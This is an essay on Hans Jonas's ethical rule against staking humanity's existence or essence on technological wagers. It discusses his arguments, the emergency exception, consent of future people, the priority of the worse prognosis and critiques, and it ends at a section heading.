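# The imperative never to stake humanity's existence on technological wagers

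## What does the imperative say, and where does it come from?

The imperative never to stake humanity's existence is a moral rule about risk that the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) published in 1979. It forbids any action that gambles with humanity's survival, or with what makes human life human, however large the expected gain. A stake is what people lose if a risky action turns out badly, and a total stake is everything they have, including their existence. The rule is the strictest part of a wider ethics for technological societies, which Jonas set out in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, published in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He had nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering in mind. The same concern now arises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time and the effort to build their successors.

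Jonas came from a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach and earned his doctorate under Martin Heidegger at Marburg in 1928. He left Germany in 1933, served in the British Army's Jewish Brigade, and learned after the war that his mother had died at Auschwitz. From 1955 to 1976 he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He never forgave Heidegger's support for Nazism. According to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), he also took it as a challenge to philosophy itself, because he questioned the point of genius and originality if they leave a thinker without basic moral judgment. Before he turned to ethics, he worked on a philosophy of biology in which every organism, just by keeping itself alive, treats its own continuation as a good. He regarded that work as his main contribution and later built the metaphysical foundation of his ethics on it.

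### Why earlier ethics no longer sufficed

Jonas's ethics began as an address to scholars of religion in Los Angeles in September 1972. The printed version, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973), claimed that all earlier ethics shared the unspoken premises that the human condition stays the same, that people can readily work out the human good on that basis, and that human action has a short reach.

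Jonas illustrates this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. People plough the Earth and net fish year after year without wearing out the land or emptying the sea. Their inventions do good or harm only within the city. So work on the non-human world raised no ethical question (Jonas excepts medicine), and moral rules such as "love thy neighbor" governed how people treated others alive at the same time. Acting well didn't require expert knowledge either. Kant thought ordinary intelligence was enough, and nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended effects of a well-considered act.

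Jonas argued that modern technology has undone all of this. The whole biosphere is now vulnerable. The effects of technology spread across the globe and far into the future. Many are irreversible, and they accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation for which past experience offers no lessons. Nobody really controls the process. Theis (2019) lists competition, population growth, the promise of an ever better life and the exercise of political control among the forces driving it. Because the power to act grows faster than the power to predict, Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a moral reason for restraint.

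The human condition is also no longer fixed. Jonas discussed research on ageing that might prolong life indefinitely, controlling behavior through drugs or electrodes, and genetically designing future people. Earlier ethical thinkers never had to decide how long a human life should last.

Earlier moralists took it for granted that there would be human beings, and this assumption matters most for the rule on stakes. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, points out that Socrates taught that the good life matters rather than mere life. A teacher can draw that contrast only while life itself is secure. Jonas similarly remarked that people could repeat the old maxim "let justice be done, and may the world perish" because the "world" they meant was a city, which others could rebuild. Once human action can destroy the whole world, people have an obligation to secure the existence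 of human beings, which was formerly the starting point of every obligation.

The phrase "all previous ethics" is sweeping and open to doubt. The book has a section on earlier forms of future-oriented ethics, so Jonas knew of possible exceptions, and the reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books wondered whether he had dismissed Aristotle too soon. But the argument can hold even if much of the history is disputed. Tiarsmith cites the Stockholm Resilience Centre's 2009 attempt to name nine environmental limits that humanity should not cross, and grants that sceptics may think the danger exaggerated. He replies that the ethical question is the same whether the tipping point is near or far off, since it is enough that collective action could end humanity.

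### Four formulations and the contrast with Kant

Jonas offered a new imperative in four versions, and repeated them in the book almost word for word:

- Act so that the effects of what you do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life."
- Do nothing whose effects would destroy the future possibility of such life.
- "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
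- When you choose now, "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will."

He treated these versions as one principle, but they are not quite equivalent. A humanity that survived indefinitely in a degraded state would satisfy the version about continuation on earth but not the ones that contain "genuine" and "wholeness."

Jonas modeled his imperative on Kant's categorical imperative, which he also criticized. Kant's rule is to act so that you can will the maxim of your action (the principle on which you act) as a universal law. Jonas took the word "can" to be about logic. A person imagines everyone acting on the maxim and checks whether the result contradicts itself. For example, a lying promise fails the test because promises would stop working if everyone lied when making them.

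The test does not rule out the end of humanity. We can suppose without contradiction that the human species will one day cease to exist, or that people alive today gain their happiness through the misery or non-existence of later generations. We can also suppose without contradiction that the present is sacrificed for the future, so logic cannot decide between the two sacrifices. They differ only in whether the series of generations continues, and a rule of consistency within the series cannot show that it ought to continue.

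Jonas's test is therefore whether an action's real effects are compatible with there being human agents in the future. Kant addressed the individual, and his universal law was a thought experiment, since no one supposes that one person's private choice will in fact become everybody's. Jonas addressed public policy, and the collective actions he worried about already shape conditions for everyone across the world, so nobody has to imagine them as universal. These actions also unfold over time, whereas Kant's test is instantaneous.

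Jonas acknowledged that a person can break the new imperative without contradicting himself, since one can will the sacrifice of a future good for a present one. He therefore could not use Kant's kind of proof, and turned to metaphysics to explain why there must be human beings at all.

Chernilo thinks Jonas's imperative is closer to Kant than Jonas believed, because both its form and its content, that later people should have the chance to govern themselves, are Kantian. Kant called it a crime against human nature to stop future generations from settling their own questions. This is a fair point about the value Jonas wanted to protect, but it is a weaker answer to his complaint, since Kant's remark is about restricting successors who exist and doesn't show that there must be successors.

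### The stricter rule on stakes

Read literally, the general imperative has a gap, because most of its versions concern effects and a gamble that succeeds may have no bad effects. Suppose a laboratory runs an experiment with one chance in a thousand of ending the human species, and nothing happens. The effects were compatible with the permanence of human life, yet running the experiment seems badly wrong.

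Jonas closed the gap in the book's second chapter, where he discusses the element of wager in human action. He wrote that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" may never become a stake "in the hazards of action" (page 37 of the English edition). The Claremont Review of Books calls this his "stark imperative." The laboratory breaks the rule when it starts the experiment, and a lucky outcome does not excuse it.

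The earlier wording already contained some of this. Where the English text has "do not compromise" the conditions of humanity's continuation, the University of Vienna's sheet of extracts, *Hans Jonas*, has the German *gefährde nicht*, "do not endanger," which covers risks that end in no harm. Page 37 adds the word "never." As worded, the rule makes no exception for a low probability of disaster or a great prize. Jonas's argument for it starts from what one person may wager when the stake belongs to others.

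He allowed an exception for emergencies. Staking everything may sometimes be permissible to avert the greatest evil, but never to obtain the greatest good. He held that great technological ventures do not qualify, because they serve meliorism, the steady improvement of what people have already achieved, rather than rescuing something under threat. Two other ideas go with the rule. The priority of the worse prognosis means that a forecast of disaster counts for more than a forecast of benefit when humanity's future is in question. The heuristics of fear is a method of imagining what could be lost in order to learn what must be protected.

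### Existence, essence and lesser catastrophes

The imperative protects both the existence of human beings and their essence, which they could lose and still survive. Essence here means what makes their life genuinely human, above all the capacity for responsibility. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* interprets the duty toward humanity as keeping morally responsible action possible.

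In the 1973 essay, Jonas asked, for example, whether societies should give schoolchildren drugs to induce an attitude of learning, calm aggression by acting electrically on the brain, or produce contentment by stimulating the right centers. Everyone might survive this and feel fine, but he thought each step leads away from responsible subjects and toward "programmed behavior systems." In a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, he argued that the absence of protest from the people of that future would itself be "the gravest accusation," since earlier generations may have manufactured the wishes of later ones.

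In a later passage of the book, which Chernilo quotes, Jonas treats what man ought to be as an open question whose answers change. The first commandment is that man should exist "as a human being," so that the possibilities stay open. This suggests that Jonas was not trying to preserve one particular picture of the good human being. Still, essence is much harder to apply than existence, because it is usually clear whether people exist and much less clear whether a drug or a device has taken away something essential.

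Extinction risk, the probability that an action or event ends the human species, is also distinct from the risk of lesser catastrophes. A war that killed half of humanity would violate the older duties of justice and charity, which Jonas said remain in force, but the survivors could carry on. By the wording on page 37, such a war stakes "man as a whole" only to the extent that it might lead to extinction or leave survivors who could no longer live as responsible agents.

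Jonas himself applied the rule more broadly, counting nuclear reactors as well as nuclear weapons among the "apocalyptic" threats (Rendall 2017, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*). A generous reading of "essence" would widen it much further. Whether anyone can obey the rule depends heavily on how broadly it applies.

### Two ethics of responsibility

The phrase "ethics of responsibility" was already famous in German before Jonas used it. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the sociologist Max Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction, which values the purity of one's principles, with an ethic of responsibility, which requires a politician to answer for the foreseeable consequences of his actions. Weber's responsible politician may use dangerous means and take large risks, provided he accepts responsibility for the results.

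By responsibility, Jonas meant a relation to something vulnerable. He wrote that when the welfare or fate of others has come into my keeping, my control over it includes an obligation for it, and using the power while neglecting the duty is a breach of trust. His model is a parent with a newborn child, who can offer nothing in return. His use of the word is easy to confuse with Weber's because both men care about consequences, but Weber's version prescribes no particular outcome, whereas Jonas's begins with the requirement that people continue to exist. Answering for the consequences also requires somebody to answer to, and after an extinction there would be nobody. Even if there are future people, Jonas wrote, "we, the culprits, will no longer be there" by the time they could complain.

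### Neighbouring ideas about risk

Discussions of the imperative draw on four terms from decision theory and public policy.

- The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Rendall, one drug is certain to relieve a patient's acne without curing it, while another has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient; the second drug will probably turn out best, but the first has the higher expected value.
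- Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without regard to probabilities. A doctor who followed it would refuse the dangerous drug even if it killed only one patient in a billion.
- The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before science has established the harm. In the version of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.
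- A de minimis threshold is a probability so small that people may disregard any risk below it. With a threshold of one in a million, the doctor could ignore the one-in-a-billion chance of death.

Like maximin, the imperative rules out a bet even when disaster is unlikely, but it applies only when humanity's existence is at stake. Commentators usually treat it as a rival to cost-benefit analysis, but Rendall defends it as a practical rule that people who care about expected value would do well to adopt.

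### The book's reception

The German title was a reply to *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* ("The Principle of Hope") by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose utopia Jonas attacks in the last chapter. In West Germany the book had readers far outside philosophy, many of them in the environmental movement, and in 1987 the German book trade awarded Jonas its Peace Prize. Chernilo reports that Jonas complained half-heartedly that the book's success owed more to the times and the rise of Green politics than to serious interest in his metaphysics. Philosophers argued over the book from several sides. One German defence, which Rendall cites, is presented in its subtitle as protecting the work from its liberal critics, its conservative admirers and Jonas himself.

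Writers on environmental policy often name Jonas as a philosophical source of the precautionary principle. The dates count against any strong version of that claim. West German law on air pollution already required operators of industrial plants to take precautions against harmful environmental effects in 1974, five years before the book was published. The essay came out a year before the law, but in English and in an American journal. More plausibly, Jonas gave later defenders of precaution a philosophical argument for a principle that lawyers and officials already had. Even so, his argument matches the principle only loosely, because the Rio version calls only for cost-effective measures, and a ban on staking humanity's existence has no such limit.

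## How does Jonas argue that humanity may never be staked?

Jonas argues for the rule on stakes in a few pages of his second chapter, under the heading "The Element of Wager in Human Action." Jonas, in *Principio de la responsabilidad* (the book's Spanish translation), starts from the element of gambling in everything people do and asks what they may ethically bet. He moves from one person's bets to a nation's and then to humanity's. Set out as numbered premises, his reasoning looks like this:

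1. Every action is partly a gamble, because nobody controls all its results and side effects.
2. Human lives are so entangled that anyone who gambles with his own goods also gambles with something that belongs to others, to which he has no right.
3. Nobody could live without doing this, so some of it is unavoidable. Doing it recklessly is still wrong.
4. Nobody may stake everything that other people have, above all their lives, for his own benefit. Doing so for their benefit needs a special justification.
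5. Only averting the greatest evil can supply that justification. Procuring the greatest good never can.
6. The great ventures of technology aim to improve on what people already have, so they lack the justification.
7. Humanity has no right to suicide, and nobody can presume that future people agree to their own non-existence.

Conclusion: the existence or essence of humanity as a whole may never become a stake.

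The first six premises rule out staking everything only when the aim is improvement. To rule it out for any purpose, Jonas also denies that there is a right to collective suicide, and he regards this denial as settling the matter.

A hypothetical case can test the steps of the argument. Suppose a world health authority can edit every embryo so that nobody born from now on will develop cancer. Parents pass the edit on to their children, and after a century or so no unedited people are left. Geneticists estimate a one in ten thousand chance that the edit will eventually make every carrier sterile. Jonas left the genetic control of future people to a later, applied work, but he already asked who would design them, on what model and with what knowledge, and whether anyone has a right to experiment on them.

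### Betting with what belongs to others

Jonas rejects the simplest answer to what a person may bet, "only what is his own," because nobody could live by it. Parents who conceive a child in the ordinary way pass on genes that may cause disease, and the child bears the consequences. Doing nothing can also put others at risk, and Jonas counts omission as a kind of action. If the health authority leaves the embryos alone, it bets with the lives of people who will later get cancer. So everyone who acts takes on some guilt, including guilt he can foresee. Jonas cites Goethe's remark that whoever acts has no conscience, and takes it to mean a readiness to become guilty in this way.

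Jonas leaves the question of how far a person may endanger others to judgment in particular cases. On principle, he rules out only recklessness, such as risking something important for a trivial aim. Editing every embryo to change its eye color would be reckless, but preventing cancer is not a trivial aim. He thinks people have a right to be reckless with their own goods and even their own lives, and that any duty not to be limits this right without cancelling it.

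Jonas is much stricter about bets that risk everything another person has. In his view, a gambler may never make such a bet for his own benefit, because he would be risking a whole to gain a part. He may not make one to save his own life either.

Taken literally, an unconditional ban on staking everything another person has for selfish ends is too strict. Someone who drives to the cinema exposes pedestrians to a very small risk of death for an evening's pleasure. A pedestrian's life is everything he has, so the drive would break the ban, yet it looks like just the kind of everyday risk that Jonas had accepted as unavoidable. The obvious repair is to limit the ban to risks above a certain probability. But his account of recklessness compares the importance of the stake with that of the aim and leaves out the odds. If the odds matter for the pedestrian, a critic can ask why they shouldn't matter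 for humanity, and why one chance in ten thousand isn't small enough. Jonas needs a reason for treating humanity differently, and he doesn't have one at this stage of the argument.

### The statesman and the emergency exception

Sometimes a person stakes everything that others have for those others' sake. Jonas's example is a statesman deciding between war and peace. He thinks nobody will deny the statesman the right to risk the nation's future existence in a matter of the utmost gravity. The statesman does this for the sake of that future, and Jonas calls such decisions terrible but morally defensible.

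The permission applies only when the leader acts to avert a terrible future, not to achieve a magnificent one. He must also act for the people he puts at risk. In the German text that the University of Vienna reproduces, the exception is for staking the interests of others *in deren Interesse* ("in their own interest"). The same sentence includes *unter Umständen* ("in certain circumstances"), which suggests that the threat of the greatest evil is necessary but may not be sufficient. A leader who could remove the threat by negotiating would presumably have no right to stake the nation on a war.

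Jonas treats good and evil differently because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He sees no good reason ever to make a bet that could win or lose everything. But he thinks it may be permissible, and even obligatory, to try to save something indispensable, even at the risk of losing everything.

A better explanation of the asymmetry is that a nation keeps what it has if its leader declines to gamble on a golden age, but may lose everything anyway if the leader declines a desperate defence. This explanation doesn't need the claim that nobody can live with the greatest evil, which is doubtful if conquest or tyranny counts as such an evil, since people have lived under both for generations.

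Suppose, in the embryo case, that an infection is making one country's population sterile and the edit happens to protect against it. On Jonas's account, the exception allows the government to edit all the country's embryos despite the danger, provided that the edit stays within its borders and nothing safer would work, because it is risking the nation to save it. The government could not take the same risk to make its citizens taller or cleverer.

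### Is curing disease rescue or improvement?

Jonas denies that the emergency exception covers the great ventures of technology. In the passage that the University of Vienna reproduces, he says they aim at meliorism, the improvement of what people already have, rather than at saving what exists or remedying what is intolerable. The most ambitious seek a paradise on Earth. Jonas writes that progress has more to do with arrogance than with necessity, and that people who pursue it may lose what they can't do without for the sake of a surplus they could partly forgo. He concludes that the ban on total stakes applies again in full, and that the interests at stake here are those of future people.

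The original embryo program, against cancer, is harder to classify. A cure would rescue a woman with a tumor, but for humanity, which has always survived despite cancer, it would be an improvement. Jonas preferred to judge from the standpoint of the species. In a 1969 essay on medical experiments with human subjects, he had already called progress an optional goal and argued that slower progress against disease would not threaten society, however bitter it is for the sick. In the book he compares humanity to a patient and argues that, where its life is concerned, people must prefer poor palliatives to a promising radical cure that might kill it. He allows that an individual patient may choose differently.

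This comparison suggests a fairly stable way to draw the line, although Jonas doesn't put it in these terms. A rescue can justify staking something only if people would otherwise lose it. The statesman may stake the nation because the nation is in danger, and a dying patient may stake her life on an operation because she is about to lose it. Cancer kills individuals but does not threaten the species, so no cure for it could justify staking the species. Applying this test doesn't require judging how bad cancer is, and the result is the same whether the authority calls its program a cure or an enhancement.

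However, the test doesn't quite fit the passage on meliorism, where Jonas says that technology aims neither to save what exists nor to remedy the intolerable. A condition can be intolerable without threatening collective existence. Cancer kills millions of people every year, and a defender of the program could reasonably call that intolerable. What people find intolerable also depends on what they can change. Parents once expected to lose some of their children to infectious disease, but nobody would accept this now where vaccines and antibiotics are available. As technology advances, more of what used to count as improvement comes to look like rescue, so the exception covers more cases.

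Jonas argues in part that the present state of humanity is not intolerable overall. In his discussion of forecasts, he concedes that people living in general misery could stake what they have with some confidence, like the proletarians who had nothing to lose but their chains. He denies that the advocates of technological ventures can reason this way, because they take pride in human knowledge and judgment. Nobody can consistently trust these capacities to redesign humanity while treating them as too poor to be worth preserving. This is a good reply to someone who despises human nature as it is, but it is less effective against the health authority, which may value human capacities highly and want to stop people from dying at fifty.

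A passage in Jonas's first chapter makes the line look even less clear. He says that doctors clearly do good when they relieve mental patients of distressing symptoms, but that only an imperceptible step separates this from relieving society of the nuisance of difficult people. His point was that a medical technique can gradually become a means of social control. But if one technique can both relieve suffering and serve the convenience of others, with no clear boundary between the two, a rule that classifies ventures by their purpose will often be hard to apply.

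Some cases are still clear. Editing embryos for better memory is improvement, and editing them to resist an infection that is ending human reproduction is rescue. The distinction works reasonably well if "the greatest evil" means losing what people would be staking. If it includes everything they find intolerable, almost any ambitious medical program could qualify as rescue.

The requirement that the gamble be for the benefit of the people at risk also rules out a different cancer treatment, one that cures people alive today but may make their descendants sterile. The patients would be staking what belongs to later people to save themselves, which Jonas forbids even when the gambler's life depends on it. The embryo program is a harder case because the people who bear the risk would also enjoy the benefit.

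### Why a nation may be staked and humanity may not

Jonas writes that even a leader who risks his tribe, city or nation knows that there will still be a humanity and a living world after the catastrophe. So large a risk can be defensible only on that assumption, so a leader may not use any means that could annihilate humanity, even to save his own nation. Nuclear war was the obvious example when Jonas wrote. A government could be allowed to edit its own country's embryos against the infection, but not to release an edit that would spread through the whole species.

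Suppose the health authority responds by leaving a tenth of humanity unedited, so that people can carry on if the edit fails. The program then no longer stakes humanity as a whole, and the final prohibition doesn't apply. But it still stakes everything the other nine tenths have, and does so for the sake of improvement, so on Jonas's view it remains wrong. His ban on total stakes for improvement protects people, however few they are, and his separate ban on staking humanity protects something more.

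When a nation perishes, the survival of other nations is little comfort to its members. Each of them loses everything, just as each would if the whole species died. So if the difference between a nation and humanity is morally decisive, the reason must involve more than what the gambler owes to the people he puts at risk, which is all the earlier premises covered. Jonas supplies that reason by asserting that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. He warns against confusing this with the individual's duty to live, which is only conditional. One can speak of an individual's right to suicide, he says, but not of humanity's.

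If everyone alive agreed to a version of the edit that was certain to leave them sterile, nobody would kill anyone, and the last generation would live out its natural span. If each adult may be reckless with his own life, it isn't obvious why all adults together may not end the series of generations, since nobody else exists whose goods they would be gambling with. Most of the earlier premises don't bear on this plan, and only humanity's duty to exist counts against it.

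In practice, unanimous agreement will never happen, because there are always children, who cannot agree, and adults who would refuse. A venture that might kill people who are already alive therefore stakes the lives of unwilling people, and the ban on total stakes rules it out before the question of collective suicide arises. The argument depends entirely on the contested duty mainly where the harm would come slowly and consist of people never being born, as in the embryo case.

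Jonas says in this passage that he still has to prove the duty, and at the end of the section he admits that he has so far assumed that people are responsible at all. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, quotes an earlier page where Jonas concedes that an obligation to what does not yet exist, and has no claim to exist, is hard to justify in theory and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. So the argument from gambling shows only that nobody may stake humanity if humanity ought to exist. Someone who rejects that condition can still accept the ban on gambling with unwilling people's lives, but this rule is weaker than the one Jonas announces.

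It is also unclear whether the emergency exception extends to humanity itself. Jonas introduces it when he discusses nations, and his final principle contains the word "never." But suppose the infection is making everyone on Earth sterile, and the edit is the only remedy, with an even chance of success. Leaving the embryos alone would then end the species. Jonas himself counts omission as a form of action, so refusing the edit stakes humanity at least as much as using it does. His advice to prefer poor palliatives is sensible when some palliative exists, but here there is none. The duty to keep humanity in existence then seems to favor the edit, because only the edit gives humanity a chance. If this is right, "never" should mean "never, unless humanity would otherwise be lost," and the matching test applies to the species as well as to the nation and the patient.

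### Consent from people who do not exist

Consent often makes a risk acceptable. An operation that would be an assault on an unwilling patient is treatment for one who consents. A statesman can't ask every citizen before a war, and if he needed unanimous agreement he could never act. Jonas allows him, as trustee for the people he decides for, to presume that they would agree.

This further supports the distinction between averting evil and pursuing good. Citizens disagree deeply about which splendid future, if any, would be worth risking everything for, but much less about wanting to escape annihilation. A leader can therefore more plausibly presume their agreement to a desperate defence than to a gamble on utopia. Jonas doesn't draw this connection, but earlier in the chapter he says people recognise evil more readily than good and differ less about it.

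Jonas denies that anyone can obtain or presume future humanity's agreement to its own non-existence or dehumanisation. He considers presuming it almost lunatic. Even if someone did, he adds, others would have to reject the presumption because humanity has a duty to exist. So in his view, no one's consent could ever permit the stake.

The main difficulty with gambling on behalf of future people is that the gamble also decides whether there will be anyone to endorse it. Being unable to ask them is a lesser problem. Parents can't ask a newborn baby either, but they still make risky decisions on the baby's behalf by considering what would be good for the child, or what the child would later endorse. If the embryo program succeeds, later generations will live without cancer and will probably be glad that their ancestors took the chance. If it fails, there will eventually be nobody to object. Almost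 everyone able to look back from the distant future would therefore approve of the gamble, whatever the odds had been, so their approval is very weak evidence that it was right.

The approval of altered successors would be no better as evidence. If the edit left everyone fertile but dulled the capacity for responsibility, the edited people might never protest, and Jonas did not find such silence reassuring. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his reason, that people finally consult "the 'ought' that stands above both of us." He means that later people, like earlier ones, have a duty to live as genuine human beings. For him, the main crime is depriving them of the ability to fulfil that duty, and frustrating their wishes is secondary. He even says that if we could ask them whether they want this burden, we would not.

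Jonas's position is uncomfortable because he wants to protect people's capacity to answer for themselves, but gives their answer no authority over whether they should have this capacity. A defender can reply that people's consent counts only if they have the capacity, so earlier generations can't justify removing it by appealing to consent they themselves produced. This reply works well against deliberate manipulation, but less well if well-informed people with all their faculties intact freely decided that humanity should end. In that case, Jonas has to fall back on the duty to exist.

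Jonas's own view of rights creates another difficulty. He holds that something that does not exist makes no claims, has no rights that anyone could violate, and has no right to come into existence. Joel Feinberg, whom Tiarsmith cites, similarly found that future generations have no actual interest in coming into being. Consent normally works by waiving a claim. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, gives up her complaint against being cut open. If people who will never exist have no claims, they have nothing to waive, so the absence of their consent can't be what makes it wrong to prevent them from existing. Jonas's remark that future people cannot agree to their own non-existence is therefore true, but it supports his conclusion less than it first seems to.

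Tiarsmith finds a paradox of this kind in John Rawls's theory of justice, in which fair principles are those that self-interested people would choose without knowing their own place in society. A generation fails in its obligations if it leaves its successors a depleted world, but it can escape those obligations by depleting the world so thoroughly that there are no successors. In the embryo case, an authority would wrong later people if its edit left them chronically ill, but it would wrong no one if its edit led to nobody being born. Rawls's imaginary choice does little to solve this, because the choosers know that they belong to some generation, even though they don't know which. None of them risks never existing, so they have no self-interested reason to insist that the generations continue. Tiarsmith concludes that people must settle whether humanity ought to continue before they can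 say what they owe to its later members.

Jonas saw that an ethics based only on the complaints of future people could count in favor of extinction. During the Hitler years he often heard despairing emigrant couples say that one must not bring children into a world like this. A conscientious pessimist who generalised their thought would make the existence of later people depend on how well they could expect to live, and if the forecast were bleak enough, he might conclude that it was kinder to have no successors. Jonas instead takes it as settled that there must be human beings, and derives from this the conditions that the living have to secure for them.

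## Why should the worst prognosis count for more?

People can follow a ban on staking humanity's existence only if they can tell which ventures would stake it. In the embryo case, the geneticists supplied a figure of one in ten thousand. For most new technologies, nobody has such a figure, and experts disagree about whether there is any danger at all. Jonas relied on the heuristics of fear to find out what a new technology might take away, and on the priority of the worse prognosis to choose between forecasts when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. Readers often treat these as one idea, but a person could accept either without the other.

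### Learning from what people would hate to lose

The heuristics of fear relies on people recognising evil more readily than good. Healthy people, for example, seldom think about their health. Jonas says that nobody would prize truthfulness without having encountered lies, or freedom without having encountered its absence. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his conclusion that moral philosophy must "consult our fears prior to our wishes" to find out what people really cherish.

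People learn from experience to fear familiar dangers, but nobody has lived in a society whose members were genetically designed, so people have to imagine its dangers. Jonas argues that they have a duty to form an idea of the remote effects of technology, and then to call up a feeling that fits what they have imagined. The feeling takes effort because the victims are strangers who don't exist yet, whereas the fear of violent death, on which Thomas Hobbes built his political theory, comes to everyone without effort.

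An imagined future can show us what we value even if it is unlikely. Jonas recommends well-informed science fiction for this purpose and mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A reader repelled by Huxley's contented, engineered citizens learns that she cares about something besides contentment.

But people also recoil from things that turn out to be harmless. The first birth after in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, alarmed many commentators, and few people now think that anyone conceived in this way has lost something essential. Revulsion shows that a person values something, but not that she is right to value it. Jonas partly conceded this when he called the heuristics of fear "not the last word in the search for goodness" but a very useful first one. Franzini Tibaldeo accordingly corrects the ethicist Denis Müller, who took fear to be the foundation of the imperative. Its foundation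 is Jonas's theory of being, and fear only directs attention to what is in danger. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that distinguishing insight from prejudice depends entirely on the theory.

### The rule on forecasts

Jonas saw that an imagined possibility is enough for discovering a principle but seems useless for making policy. The effects of a technology on society and the biosphere are too complex to compute, people are unpredictable, and nobody knows what later inventions will change. In his 2005 conference paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy adds that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. An official who wants to go ahead with a technology can therefore answer every warning with an equally possible success story.

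Such stories were plentiful when Jonas wrote. *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?* (Nielsen-Sikora, 2015) places his book in the context of the futurology of the 1960s and 1970s. Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute stressed the opportunities of social change and offered forecasts for the next two hundred years, though no data could support predictions over such a span. Ossip Flechtheim and the Club of Rome expected much worse.

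Jonas argued that people should give the prophecy of doom a greater hearing than the prophecy of bliss. He stated the rule on page 70 of the German edition and later shortened it to *in dubio pro malo*, "when in doubt, favor the bad," a play on the legal maxim that doubt favors the accused. A court acquits for lack of proof on the view that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, and it doesn't thereby declare the accused innocent. Similarly, someone can follow Jonas's rule while thinking that disaster is unlikely.

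Jonas did not think fear should guide people in every age. In a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, he allowed that there are times when "hope and daring" should lead, but denied that the present was one of them. That judgment and two of his three reasons for the rule depend on his account of what modern technology does.

### Leaps, momentum and inheritance

Jonas argues that an undertaking can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. In small matters, people can tolerate many failures for the sake of an occasional success, but in the greatest and irreversible matters they can tolerate none. He contrasts technology with evolution, which works through small changes and never risks everything at once, so it can go through countless failures and keep the few small successes. Technology compresses many small steps into a few enormous ones and so loses this safety.

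Some mathematics supports the idea that large changes usually fail. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the biologist Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope that is almost in focus. A tiny random turn of the adjustment has about an even chance of improving the image, while a large one almost certainly makes it worse. The more features have to fit together, the faster the chance of improvement falls as the change gets bigger. But Fisher was describing random changes, and engineers design theirs, so his result supports Jonas only on side effects that nobody foresaw, where design gives no protection.

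Evolution is also a poor model of safety, since nearly all the species that ever lived have died out. Its small steps did protect life as a whole, because no single failure ended everything. That is still enough to support Jonas's practical advice to avoid changing the whole of humanity at once.

His argument about momentum is that people lose control of the technical developments they start. He writes that they are free to take the first step but are slaves at the second and every later one. In a city built around the car, for example, homes, shops and jobs are miles apart, so even residents who would have preferred trams need cars. Dupuy gives a more technical account of the same process. Positive feedback amplifies small early fluctuations in technical systems until their direction seems inevitable to the people inside them. Ecosystems absorb damage up to a threshold and then change abruptly,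 so the warning signs come too late.

Jonas infers from this that people have a duty to be vigilant at the beginning, while correction is still possible. Even people who only maximise expected value have reason to agree. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that someone indifferent to risk should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step if waiting will bring better information. But Jonas overstates how helpless people become. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer, decades after industry had adopted them. That case was favourable because there were few producers and substitutes were within reach. It suggests that momentum varies between technologies, so forecasters have to estimate it for each one.

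The argument about inheritance is about what people would lose. Jonas calls the subject of technological development sacrosanct because human beings inherited from evolution the capacity to tell good from bad. Nobody designed that capacity or would know how to rebuild it. In a phrase that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, humanity has a "supreme duty to preserve it intact."

Of the three arguments, only the last, the appeal to inheritance, is specific to humanity. Large leaps and runaway momentum are also reasons for caution about a dam or a banking system. The appeal to inheritance explains why losing humanity is not comparable to missing an improvement, which people can usually try for again. Like the ban on staking humanity's existence, it presupposes that humanity has a duty to exist.

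### The reverse of Descartes, and Pascal without the selfishness

Jonas contrasted his rule with René Descartes's method of doubt. Descartes wanted an unshakable foundation for knowledge, so he treated whatever he could doubt as false. Jonas tells people to treat a doubtful but possible disaster of the relevant kind as certain.

Descartes's aim is less opposed to Jonas's than it looks, because Descartes never meant his method of doubt for practical decisions. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he adopted provisional rules for living while he doubted. One was to follow the most probable opinion when he couldn't find the true one, and to act on it as firmly as if it were certain. He compared himself to a traveller lost in a forest, who should keep walking in one direction because he will at least end up somewhere. Both philosophers therefore let people act on a doubtful belief as though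 it were certain. They disagree over whether it should be the most probable belief, as Descartes held, or the worst credible one, as Jonas held.

Jonas also compared his principle to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Pascal argued that a person who can't know whether God exists should bet that he does. If God exists, the believer gains eternal happiness, and if not, she has given up only some worldly pleasures. Pascal wrote in the *Pensées* that "the finite is annihilated in the presence of the infinite," so no finite loss counts against an infinite gain. Jonas called his principle a kind of Pascalian wager without the selfishness, since the bettor is concerned for humanity and not for her own salvation.

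Jonas also found a fault in Pascal's arithmetic. If there is no eternity, a short life on earth is all that anyone has, and it is infinitely more than nothing, so a person who gives it up for the sake of heaven may be making an infinite sacrifice. Pascal advises people to give up something finite for a chance of an infinite gain, whereas Jonas forbids them to risk everything for a finite one. He bases this ban on the principle that annihilation is never a permissible risk, however improbable, rather than on a calculation.

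### The rules on a numerical example

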